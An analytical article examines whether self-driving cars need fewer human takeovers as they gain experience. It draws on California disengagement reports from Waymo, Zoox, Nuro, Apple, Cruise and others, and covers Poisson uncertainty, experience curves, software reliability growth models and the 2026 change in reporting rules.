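# Do Self-Driving Cars Need Less Human Intervention as They Gain Driving Experience?

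## The claim and how human takeovers are counted

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car. Companies usually test these systems on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who takes control when something goes wrong. A disengagement happens when self-driving mode ends during a drive, whether the software gave up control or the person took it. The takeover rate is the number of human takeovers per mile driven. Its inverse, miles per disengagement, rises as the rate falls.

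Many people conclude from these numbers that an AI system that learns from experience needs less human help as it gains experience. Waymo (2019), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, made this argument about its test cars in California, which went from one disengagement per 5,595 miles in 2017 to one per 11,017 miles in 2018. The company took the lower rate as proof that the cars were getting better at handling varied situations, and called the connection between its road miles and its simulated miles "key to our improvement rate".

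That reasoning joins up four statements:

- Takeover rates fall over time.
- Accumulated driving causes the fall.
- The recorded rate tracks how much human help the system needs.
- The trend will continue, or will appear in other fields where AI systems gather experience.

Each needs its own evidence, and a case can support one without supporting the next. A company that moved its test cars from city streets to freeways would probably report a falling takeover rate even if its software had learned nothing. Another company's software might learn from its miles while the published rate understates how much help the cars need, because office staff now do part of the safety driver's old job. A trend that held for five years, for good reasons, can also stop in the sixth.

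### Who helps the car, and how

In supervised driving, the system steers and brakes, but a person in the car must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla sells such a system to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD). Testing with a safety driver is similar, except that the driver has special training and the company wants to find faults in a system it hopes to run without a driver. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for control. Waymo calls miles driven this way "rider-only" miles.

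SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a person still drives, with help from the system. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state without human help, but only within its operating domain, which is the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its makers allow it to drive.

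A Level 4 car can still get stuck. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gave the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane when the only way round crosses a double yellow line. If a person in an operations centre steers the car past with a joystick and a video feed, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the car as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car drives itself past, that is remote assistance, and the car remains Level 4.

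Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's staff as assisting the car, not driving it. They answer requests from the car, do not monitor it continuously, and give advice that the software can reject. According to Waymo (2024), that advice can include a proposed path, and if the car stops and cannot resume, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it by hand. But the safety specialist Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a single extra input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that the car arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help. Whichever definition is right, a count of takeovers by people in the car leaves out all of this help, and it falls to zero when a company removes the safety driver, whatever the software can do.

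Takeovers with a person aboard also come in different kinds. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) separates passive disengagements, in which the software detects a fault or a danger and hands over control, from active ones, in which the driver steps in without the software having detected a problem. Under California's testing rules, companies have had to report disengagements that follow a technology failure or that safe operation requires, which leaves room for judgement. In the *FSD Community Tracker*, a log of drives with Tesla's system, a disengagement counts as critical if it averted something like a crash, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road, and as non-critical if the driver was correcting a wrong lane or being courteous to another driver.

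*What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that companies also train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary. Waymo identifies these by simulating what would have happened if the human had not acted. The car might have handled the situation, blocked traffic, drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, or hit something. A raw count of takeovers gives all these cases the same weight.

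Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, see this as part of a wider problem in which people read records that regulators collect for monitoring as test scores. The recorded event may not reflect the ability in question, and the count may lack a suitable denominator. The roads may differ from those the conclusion is about, and the company that logs the events may influence what counts as one. The records still have some value, but a separate argument is needed to show that fewer takeovers mean a car needs less help.

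### How driving could improve the software

The most direct route runs through training data. Much of a modern driving system consists of neural networks, which engineers fit to recorded examples instead of programming by hand, and more miles supply more examples of more situations. (Researchers describe the usual pattern with a scaling law, a fitted formula in which error shrinks as data, model size or computation grows.)

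Driving more miles also exposes faults that engineers can then repair. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this process. A program called the Critic scans records of driverless trips and flags poor driving. The company generates an example of what the car should have done, trains the driving model on it, tests the new model in simulation, and releases it only after a safety review. By this reasoning, a takeover is good news because it reveals a fault. Waymo made the same point in 2019, adding that more takeovers would occur whenever its cars entered new territory or learned new skills.

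Finding faults through driving probably has diminishing returns. A fault that appears on average once in a million miles has about a 37% chance of not appearing in any given million miles. As engineers fix the common faults, a growing share of those that remain are rare, so finding each new one takes more driving.

Simulation can avoid that cost. Engineers can take one recorded near-collision and rerun it with rain, heavier traffic, or a different response from their own car. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that also generates scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of general video. To the extent that this works, some of the improvement comes from video unrelated to Waymo's cars, and less of it can be attributed to the company's mileage.

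Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) nonetheless argues that nothing can replace driverless miles, because human supervisors and simulators remove difficulties that the car would otherwise have to resolve alone. This seems partly plausible, because when a safety driver steps in early, no one learns what the car would have done. But Waymo has an interest in the value of its own miles, and it does not compare systems that differ only in how many driverless miles they had.

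### What else changes over the same years

In the same post, Waymo credits not only mileage but also the use of lidar (laser ranging) and radar alongside cameras, detailed maps, a move from many small models to a few large ones, and a separate layer of software that blocks unsafe plans. Computing power also grew. A plot of takeovers against cumulative miles therefore also reflects better hardware and model design. These causes are hard to separate even in principle, because a large model can make use of more data than a small one.

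The roads matter at least as much. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that highways are likely to produce fewer disengagements than crowded urban streets, and that a drive to test a new component will differ from one to collect data on a finished system. Suppose a fleet needs one takeover per 2,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on freeways. If it cuts the city's share of its miles from 80% to 20%, its published average rises from about 2,400 miles per takeover to about 7,100, with no change in the software. A company's rate can also get worse while its system improves, if it sends the cars to harder places.

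The takeover rate also depends on the driver. Drivers who come to trust a car may take over less often even if the car hasn't changed, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes. Zhao and colleagues add the more worrying possibility that, as the software improves, drivers pay less attention and are slower to believe that anything is wrong, so some dangerous moments pass without a takeover and, by luck, without a crash. The takeover rate would then fall faster than the need for help.

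Distrust can keep the number of human takeovers high. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports an earlier finding that software-initiated disengagements had decreased while the rate of driver-initiated ones stayed high, and attributes this to a continuing lack of trust. But the counts alone are equally consistent with drivers catching mistakes that the software did not recognise.

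### What a handful of takeovers can show

Good systems produce few takeovers, and small counts are noisy. If a fleet drives 40,000 miles with 4 takeovers, the obvious estimate is 10,000 miles per takeover. Statisticians commonly use the Poisson distribution to judge how far off such an estimate might be. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

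The exact 95% interval contains the values of μ that fit reasonably well with the observed count. Its lower end is the μ at which 4 or more events would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the μ at which 4 or fewer would. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists these limits as 1.0899 and 10.2416. Dividing 40,000 miles by each gives a range from about 3,900 to 36,700 miles per takeover. One takeover more or fewer changes the picture noticeably:

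| Takeovers in 40,000 miles | Estimated miles per takeover | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,300 | 4,600 to 64,700 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3,900 to 36,700 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 3,400 to 24,600 |

So one nervous driver's decision to take over can cut the headline figure by a fifth. With more data, such as 40 takeovers in 400,000 miles, the estimate is still 10,000 miles per takeover, but the interval narrows to roughly 7,300 to 14,000.

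The same caution applies to changes between years. Suppose a fleet drives 40,000 miles in each of two years and its takeovers drop from 8 to 4. The observed rate has halved, but if the true rate had not changed, 12 takeovers would still split at least that unevenly between the two years about 39% of the time. Real takeovers also tend to cluster, for instance around a new construction site on a daily route, which makes the true uncertainty wider than the Poisson interval.

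Zero takeovers do not mean a rate of zero. For this case there is a shortcut, the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons with spotless records: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the probability per trial is about 3/n. It works because an expected count of 3 leaves a probability of e^(−3), about 5%, of seeing nothing. After 40,000 miles without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one per 13,300 miles. (The McMaster table has 3.6889 instead of 3 for zero events, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

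The rule requires many miles when events are rare. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues use this figure, from the RAND Corporation, for comparison. Dividing three by the human rate, as the rule does, gives the same result.

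### Measuring a trend against time and against miles

A doubling time expresses improvement against the calendar. Divide the later miles per takeover by the earlier figure, take the logarithm, and compare it with the logarithm of 2:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later figure / earlier figure)

If a hypothetical fleet goes from 5,000 to 15,000 miles per takeover in 24 months, the doubling time is 24 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 15 months.

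The claim about experience calls for a different measure, with cumulative miles in place of time. Economists have a model for this in the experience curve, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines as a plot of a technology's cost against its cumulative production. The hypothesis that the curve follows a power law is known as Wright's law. Applied to driving, it becomes

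takeover rate = a × (cumulative miles)^(−b)

where a is a constant and b, the experience exponent, expresses how strongly the rate falls with mileage. Between two points, b = ln(earlier rate / later rate) / ln(later miles / earlier miles). Suppose the same fleet's cumulative total rose from 1 million to 10 million miles over those 24 months. Its rate fell to a third while its miles grew tenfold, so b = ln 3 / ln 10, about 0.48. Each doubling of cumulative miles then goes with a 28% drop in the takeover rate.

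The doubling time and the exponent describe the past equally well but can give very different forecasts. Based on the doubling time, the fleet should triple its miles per takeover again in another 24 months, but based on the exponent, it must first reach 100 million cumulative miles. That will take 20 years if it keeps driving 9 million miles every two years.

Past data often cannot show whether to forecast takeover rates from miles driven or from time, because a power law in cumulative miles and an exponential trend in time trace the same curve when those miles grow by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that the two are hard to tell apart in industrial production, where experience usually grows this smoothly. Irregular mileage would be more informative. If a fleet sat parked for a year and its takeover rate still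 fell after it returned to the road, accumulated driving could hardly be the whole explanation. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites an analysis of military products in the Second World War in which growing experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to falling costs. The split for driving software could be quite different.

Even a well-fitted curve describes only earlier versions of the software. Zhao and colleagues consider such curves useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because any update can make the system worse, and a forecast based on past takeovers will not reflect the change until failures occur.

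Some forecasts are simpler and give a mileage target. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) compared that figure with the miles owners had driven with FSD. Carscoops later reported that owners had driven more than 10.03 billion miles with FSD, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, and that Tesla had still not delivered an unsupervised version to its customers.

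## Reported takeovers in California tests, 2015 to 2025

California has the longest public record for checking forecasts like these. From 2014 until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they disengaged. Waymo's rate fell from one disengagement per 1,244 miles in 2015 to one per 19,234 miles in 2025, a fifteenfold improvement, while its cars drove many millions of miles. On its face, this supports the claim that experience reduces the need for help, but the support is less consistent from year to year and from company to company.

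### What companies had to report

California's definition of a disengagement covered only technology failures and cases in which safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control" (quoted in full in Crowe, 2019, *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust*). The DMV chose this wording to stop companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement", according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. On that reading, a driver switching the system off to go to lunch did not need to be reported.

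Each reporting year ran from December to November. On its form, California DMV (2021) asked companies whether a driver was present at each disengagement and whether the car could operate without one. Companies also reported each vehicle's monthly miles and yearly total of disengagements. According to Claims Journal, they had to give enough detail about weather, traffic or roadworks to explain what triggered each disengagement. Starting with the 2020 reports, the DMV published whether the driver or the software had ended self-driving mode (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

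The reporting rule did not cover driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or driving with any system below SAE Level 3 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The last exclusion kept Tesla's FSD out of the reports, because Tesla describes it to regulators as a Level 2 driver-assistance system.

The rule gave companies a good deal of discretion over what to report. According to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), some might report a takeover that simulation later showed to be unnecessary, while others might not. The technology writer Brad Templeton explains in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that driving software constantly tests itself and produces many warnings, and each team decides which ones are serious enough for the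 software to hand over control. Critics cited in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* thought the definition let companies leave out certain failures, such as a car that ran a red light to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

Companies set their own thresholds for automatic disengagements and can change them, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the threshold may have changed from one year to the next. None of this means that companies cheated.

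### Waymo's figures year by year

The first two rows of the table below come from Automotive Fleet's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Becoming Smarter, More Decisive* (2017), which took the figures from Waymo's own filing. The 2017 row combines Claims Journal (2018) with the exact mileage from The Robot Report. The 2018 and 2020 figures come from Crowe, the 2019 figures from VentureBeat, and the 2021 figures from Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. The 2022 rate comes from a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica, *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*. The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report, and the 2025 figures from a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. For 2024, the release reports only that Waymo did worse than in 2025.

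| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | 4,300 to 6,200 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,595 | 4,400 to 7,300 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | about 115 | 11,017 | 9,200 to 13,400 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 19,600 to 48,400 |
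| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | 7,000 to 8,900 |
| 2022 | – | – | 17,060 | – |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | 15,100 to 19,900 |
| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 | – |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |

(The counts for 2018 and 2019 follow from the miles and the published rates. The intervals assume independent events, so they are probably too narrow.)

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose 8.9-fold from 2015 to 2018, doubling on average every 11 months or slightly more. From 2018 to 2025 the figure rose only 1.75-fold, a rate that would double it every 8.7 years.

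Neither number describes a steady process. The first averages a fourfold jump in 2016, almost no change in 2017 and a doubling in 2018. The second depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from 2021 instead of 2018, the doubling time to 2025 is about three years. Measured from 2020, there is no doubling time, because the 2025 figure is 36% lower than the 2020 figure. However, the 2020 peak is based on only 21 disengagements and its interval overlaps the one for 2025, so part of it may have been luck. The gain from 2023 to 2025 could also be noise, since chance would produce a gap of that size about a third of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

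Waymo's annual mileage in California and its miles per disengagement moved in opposite directions in 2020 and 2021. During the pandemic year of 2020, Waymo drove less than half as far as it had in 2019, and its miles per disengagement more than doubled. In 2021 it drove nearly four times as far as in 2020, and its miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters. By then it had reported about 4.8 million test miles in the state, so a simple lack of experience can't explain the drop.

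California mileage, however, is a weak measure of how much driving the software had to learn from. Waymo counted more than 10 million road miles nationwide by the end of 2018, while its California reports up to then total about 2.7 million. In early 2020, the company said that most of its large-scale road driving took place in Phoenix, VentureBeat reported. Waymo's engineers also used simulation to learn more from each disengagement. Automotive Fleet quotes Dmitri Dolgov, then head of Waymo's self-driving technology, crediting the 2016 improvement to this practice, in which they could create hundreds or even thousands of variations on a single event.

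The table shows that Waymo's takeover rate fell a great deal, mostly in the early years. It cannot show how much of the fall came from miles driven in California, miles driven elsewhere, or simulation and redesign. The cars and the roads also changed, which further complicates the comparison.

### Why the slow years after 2018 do not show stagnation

Waymo's setback in 2021 had at least two possible causes. Waymo blamed the introduction of a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-Pace, according to Hawkins. The market research firm IDTechEx pointed to the company's move into San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Templeton accepted the first explanation and thought the second might also have contributed. He added that nobody could measure how much harder San Francisco was than Silicon Valley, because Waymo had changed the car and the city at the same time.

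Either explanation would fit the rapid recovery, in which miles per disengagement more than doubled by 2022. A company that moves its software to a new car, with sensors in new positions, may have to fix many faults that it had already fixed on the old one. This does not fit a simple learning curve well. Some of what a driving system gains from experience is apparently specific to the vehicle and place in which it gained it.

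After 2021, the larger distortion came from miles that companies no longer had to report. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing, and for deployment, which means offering the technology commercially. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) notes that companies had to report disengagements and miles under the two testing permits but not under a deployment permit. Reported test miles for all companies fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, which the authority attributed mainly to Waymo's shift from testing to deployment.

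The test reports soon left out more miles than they included. Waymo says its cars drove about 13.5 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2024 and another 5 million in Los Angeles. All companies together reported 3.9 million test miles with a safety driver that year.

Waymo removes safety drivers first where it trusts the software most, so the driving the software handles best drops out of the statistics and the hardest driving stays. Suppose a company's cars need one takeover per 60,000 miles in familiar districts and one per 6,000 in unfamiliar ones, and the company splits its test miles evenly between them. It will report about 10,900 miles per disengagement. The company then opens a driverless service in the familiar districts and continues to test only in the unfamiliar ones. If its software meanwhile becomes three times as good everywhere, the reported figure will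 rise by only 65%, to 18,000.

Waymo's test program kept adding new places and vehicles. In November 2025, the DMV approved an expansion of Waymo's deployment area that included San Diego and Sacramento, and allowed it to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to a letter from Waymo to the state's utilities commission. Preparing for that expansion presumably produced some of the 174 disengagements in the 2025 report. The count also includes disengagements that occur while new software versions are least proven.

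This argument removes the evidence for stagnation without showing that the software improved, because a company whose software had stopped improving could offer the same explanation. For the years when most of Waymo's cars ran empty or carried only passengers, evidence on whether the software improved has to come from other records, including those of its driverless crashes and of the help its remote staff give.

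### More miles did not always mean fewer takeovers

Other companies' reports give a rough check on whether Waymo's early pattern was typical. The table shows miles per disengagement for Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon bought in 2020; Nuro, which began with delivery vehicles; Apple, which ran a secretive car project; and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary.

| Reporting year | Zoox | Nuro | Apple | Cruise |
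|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,923 | 1,028 | 1.1 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 1,596 | 2,022 | 118 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 1,627 | 5,034 | 145 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | 7,756 | – | 20 | about 42,000 |
| 2022 | 26,292 | – | – | 95,901 |
| 2023 | 177,602 | – | 142 | none in 583,624 miles |
| 2024 | below 60,682 | 2,044 | – | – |
| 2025 | 60,682 | 646 | – | – |

Zoox has the most impressive long-run improvement of the companies still testing in 2025. Its miles per disengagement rose 37-fold between 2020 and 2025, doubling about once a year. The 2025 figure is based on 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, which gives a 95% interval of about 39,300 to 99,300 miles. Even the lower end is far above the 2020 figure. But the improvement was uneven. From 2018 to 2020, Zoox more than tripled its yearly mileage while its figure got slightly worse. In 2023 it reported only four disengagements in 710,409 miles, all of them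 by safety drivers, and then its figure dropped by at least two thirds. Chance could explain some of that drop, because the counts are small. If the true rate had been the same in 2023 and 2025, there would have been about a 3% chance that four or fewer of the two years' 24 disengagements fell in 2023.

Nuro's disengagement rate rose too much between 2024 and 2025 for chance to explain. It had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, when its rate was almost eight times what it had been in 2020. By 2025 the company, which had previously carried groceries, was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The new vehicle and service might have raised Nuro's rate, as the Jaguar and San Francisco raised Waymo's. In a press release that also attacks an Uber ballot measure on legal liability, Consumer Watchdog reads the numbers as a sign that the technology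 is not ready, and the counts are compatible with either explanation.

Apple is the clearest case of more driving without fewer takeovers per mile. Its test cars drove 18,805 miles in 2020 and 452,744 in 2023, 24 times as many, but their miles per disengagement were practically the same in both years, after falling to 20 in between. Apple's one large improvement came in 2019, when its miles per disengagement rose from about one to 118 while it cut its mileage by 91%. Driving experience can hardly explain that gain, given how little Apple drove that year. A change in what Apple tested or chose to report seems more likely.

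The Chinese company Baidu reported a similar jump, from one disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 to one per 18,050 miles in 2019 (six in 108,300 miles). This 88-fold improvement put it ahead of Waymo for the year. I would be surprised if Baidu's cars were then better than Waymo's, and no one familiar with the reports seems to have concluded that they were.

 Six events in any case leave a 95% interval of roughly 8,300 to 49,200 miles, wide enough to include Waymo's figure.

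Cruise improved every year, but its record is the clearest example of how the disengagement count can change for reasons other than the cars' need for help. Its 2019 report listed one disengagement per 7,635 miles in the first half of the year and one per 20,110 in the second. VentureBeat reports that Cruise credited the difference to upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Some of the 2.6-fold improvement therefore came from how people ran the tests, but the report doesn't show how much.

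Four years later, Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 195,000 miles, which would still have been excellent. But in October of that reporting year, the DMV withdrew the company's permission for driverless operation after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* reports both facts. They don't strictly contradict each other, since the crash involved a driverless car and the disengagement count covered cars with safety drivers. Still, anyone judging readiness by disengagements would have ranked Cruise first.

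Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in September and October 2017. This can happen because crash reports and disengagement counts measure different things. When another driver hits a test car from behind, the collision produces a crash report but not necessarily a disengagement.

### The companies' objections in 2020

When the DMV published the 2019 reports in February 2020, the companies at the top of the ranking criticized it. Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish it from its competitors. The company said it did most of its development in simulation and most of its real-world driving outside California. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, called the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and said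 it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested that regulators review large volumes of raw video instead.

Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, also asked whether 100 million miles in flat, dry, empty country are comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh, according to VentureBeat. He told Claims Journal that if a company or the public judges progress by the disengagement rate, the drivers in the cars feel that pressure and behave differently. The second objection seems to me more serious.

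 A safety driver who hesitates to take over in order to protect a statistic makes the test more dangerous and the statistic better.

Companies also used their test permits for different purposes. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* noted that several large carmakers drove under 1,000 miles in 2016 with many disengagements, which suggested that their engineers were testing a component for a particular project. A DMV spokesman said in 2020 that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

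Despite these objections, Claims Journal described the reports as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the objections were valid and others disingenuous, because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Companies could have made the count more informative by writing fuller descriptions. The proposed alternatives mostly depended on information that only the companies had.

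Waymo and Cruise also cited their disengagement rates when the figures were favorable. A year before its tweets, Waymo had presented its halved rate as a sign that its cars were getting better, though it added that judging progress required more data than disengagements alone. A year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise announced in a blog post that it had averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, with none in the final three months, and called this a tenfold improvement.

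The objections apply most strongly to comparing companies and to using the takeover rate to decide when a car is ready for service. They apply less to following one company over a few years, if it keeps its cars, roads and reporting practices roughly constant. Waymo from 2015 to 2018 probably comes closest to meeting that condition, although it began testing in San Francisco in 2018. Researchers who fitted statistical models to these reports had to assume something similar.

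### What replaced the count in 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting, so the last reports cover the year to November 2025. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had also complained that companies might spend effort reporting routine events unrelated to safety.

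In explaining the change, the department described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. But it had originally explained that the definition would exclude routine disengagements. Since the regulator described its own rule in such different ways, companies could easily have applied it differently too.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) names the main replacements: system failures, vehicle immobilizations, hard braking and miles traveled, along with wider crash reporting. The details make clear how far they differ from the old count:

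- **System failures.** A company must report a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, if a test driver takes over in response.
- **Immobilizations.** These apply only to driverless cars, in testing and in deployment.
- **Hard braking.** The DMV's February 2026 proposal, set out in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), covered test cars on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
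- **Miles.** Companies must report them for deployment as well as testing.

The last change fixes the worst gap in the old series by adding commercial driverless miles to the record. Because immobilizations are now counted during both testing and deployment, a company can no longer remove its failures from the statistics by moving cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit. The braking measure also depends less on judgement, since a sensor can record it.

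Drivers often take over because working software is about to make a mistake, and the system-failure measure may miss some of these takeovers. In 2023, safety drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 reported disengagements, and the software initiated the other 21. Some of those 191 would presumably count as system failures under the new rule, but how many depends on whether a bad decision by working software qualifies as a malfunction. If companies decide it doesn't, the new numbers will leave out many of the errors that only a human noticed. None of the measures on the DMV's list counts how often a driverless car requests advice from a remote worker.

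## Forecasting takeovers from past test miles

Several research groups used California's disengagement reports to estimate how far a company's cars would drive before the next takeover. They borrowed their methods from software engineering, where testers have long had to estimate when a program will next fail, even though each repair slightly changes the program.

A software reliability growth model describes this cycle by assigning each fault a probability of causing a failure in any given mile. When a failure exposes a fault, engineers repair it. The repair lowers the overall failure rate by that fault's share, so the next gap between failures tends to be longer. The analyst fits a curve to the gaps so far and extends it to predict the next one. Faults that cause frequent failures usually show up early, so later repairs tend to bring smaller gains.

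### The power-law model

One widely used version is a power law. In NIST's *NHPP power law*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, the expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = a·t^b

and the failure rate at that moment is the slope of the curve:

failure rate = a·b·t^(b−1)

For a test fleet, t can stand for cumulative miles. If b is 1, the rate never changes, and if b lies between 0 and 1, it falls. (The experience exponent defined earlier equals 1 − b in this notation.)

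Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The model then predicts 100 takeovers in the first million miles, and the rate at the end of that million is one per 20,000 miles. After 4 million miles, the total is 200 and the rate is one per 40,000 miles. Quadrupling the miles halves the rate, and the last three million miles produce as many takeovers as the first million.

According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, 1 − b typically falls between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial tests. Long forecasts are very sensitive to this value. To cut its takeover rate to a tenth, a fleet would need about 46 times its current cumulative miles if 1 − b is 0.6, but more than 2,000 times if it is 0.3.

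Small samples also make the estimate rough. In an example from NIST, a test has ten failures in 1,500 hours. The fitted curve gives an average time between failures of 310 hours at the end of the test, but even an 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

The model also assumes that engineers keep improving the machine throughout the test. Once they stop, the failure rate stays constant, however long the machine runs. So even if the curve fits perfectly, test miles reduce takeovers only to the extent that engineers use them to improve the software.

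### Early studies of the California reports

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed reports of 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles between September 2014 and November 2016. They compared the logarithm of each car's disengagements per mile with the logarithm of cumulative miles, and found a very strong correlation of −0.87, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

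But this correlation pooled all the companies. Waymo drove more than 90% of the miles and had a takeover rate roughly 100 times lower than its competitors', so much of the pattern could reflect differences between Waymo and everyone else. The pattern may also come partly from the logarithmic plot, which cannot show cars with no takeovers. Cars with few miles therefore appear on it only if their rates are high. For example, a car that drove 50 miles appears only if it needed at least one takeover, which is a rate of at least one per 50 miles.

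The trends within companies are more informative. Waymo's median rate per car fell nearly eightfold over the three calendar years in the data. Most other companies improved at least somewhat, but the rates at Volkswagen, Bosch and Cruise did not fall as expected as they drove more miles. Bosch and Cruise had labelled all their disengagements as planned tests. Companies with high rates tended to improve more over the same distance, which Banerjee and colleagues took as a sign that these companies were fixing the easy faults first.

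The kinds of faults that remained also fit the growth model. Planning and control errors caused about 10% of Waymo's disengagements, compared with 38% at Delphi and 36% at Nissan. Banerjee and colleagues suggested that Waymo had removed many of these errors through its much longer testing. Still, no company's rate was close to zero, and they described the whole technology as in a "burn-in" phase. Zhao's group later summarised the result as falling short of the manufacturers' targets.

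Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tested the forecasts themselves. They ran eight growth models on Waymo's reports. After each takeover, each model used only the earlier gaps to predict the median distance to the next one. The researchers published detailed results for five: Goel-Okumoto, Duane, Musa-Okumoto, Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall. (Duane is the power law described above.)

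They tested the model's calibration by checking whether half of the actual gaps fell below the predicted median, a tenth fell below the predicted 10th percentile, and so on. To compare the accuracy of two models, they took the probability density that each had assigned in advance to the gap that occurred, divided one by the other, and multiplied these ratios over the whole series.

Most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto's predictions were too optimistic, while those of Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall were too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto, in which the cumulative number of failures grows logarithmically, was the best calibrated. The team then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions. This removed most of the bias, and after the 400th takeover four of the five models predicted about equally well, while Goel-Okumoto still predicted less well.

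In the corrected models, Waymo's median distance to the next takeover is about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances between takeovers follow an exponential distribution, the average is about 10,100 to 11,500 miles, which agrees well with the 11,017 miles Waymo reported for 2018.

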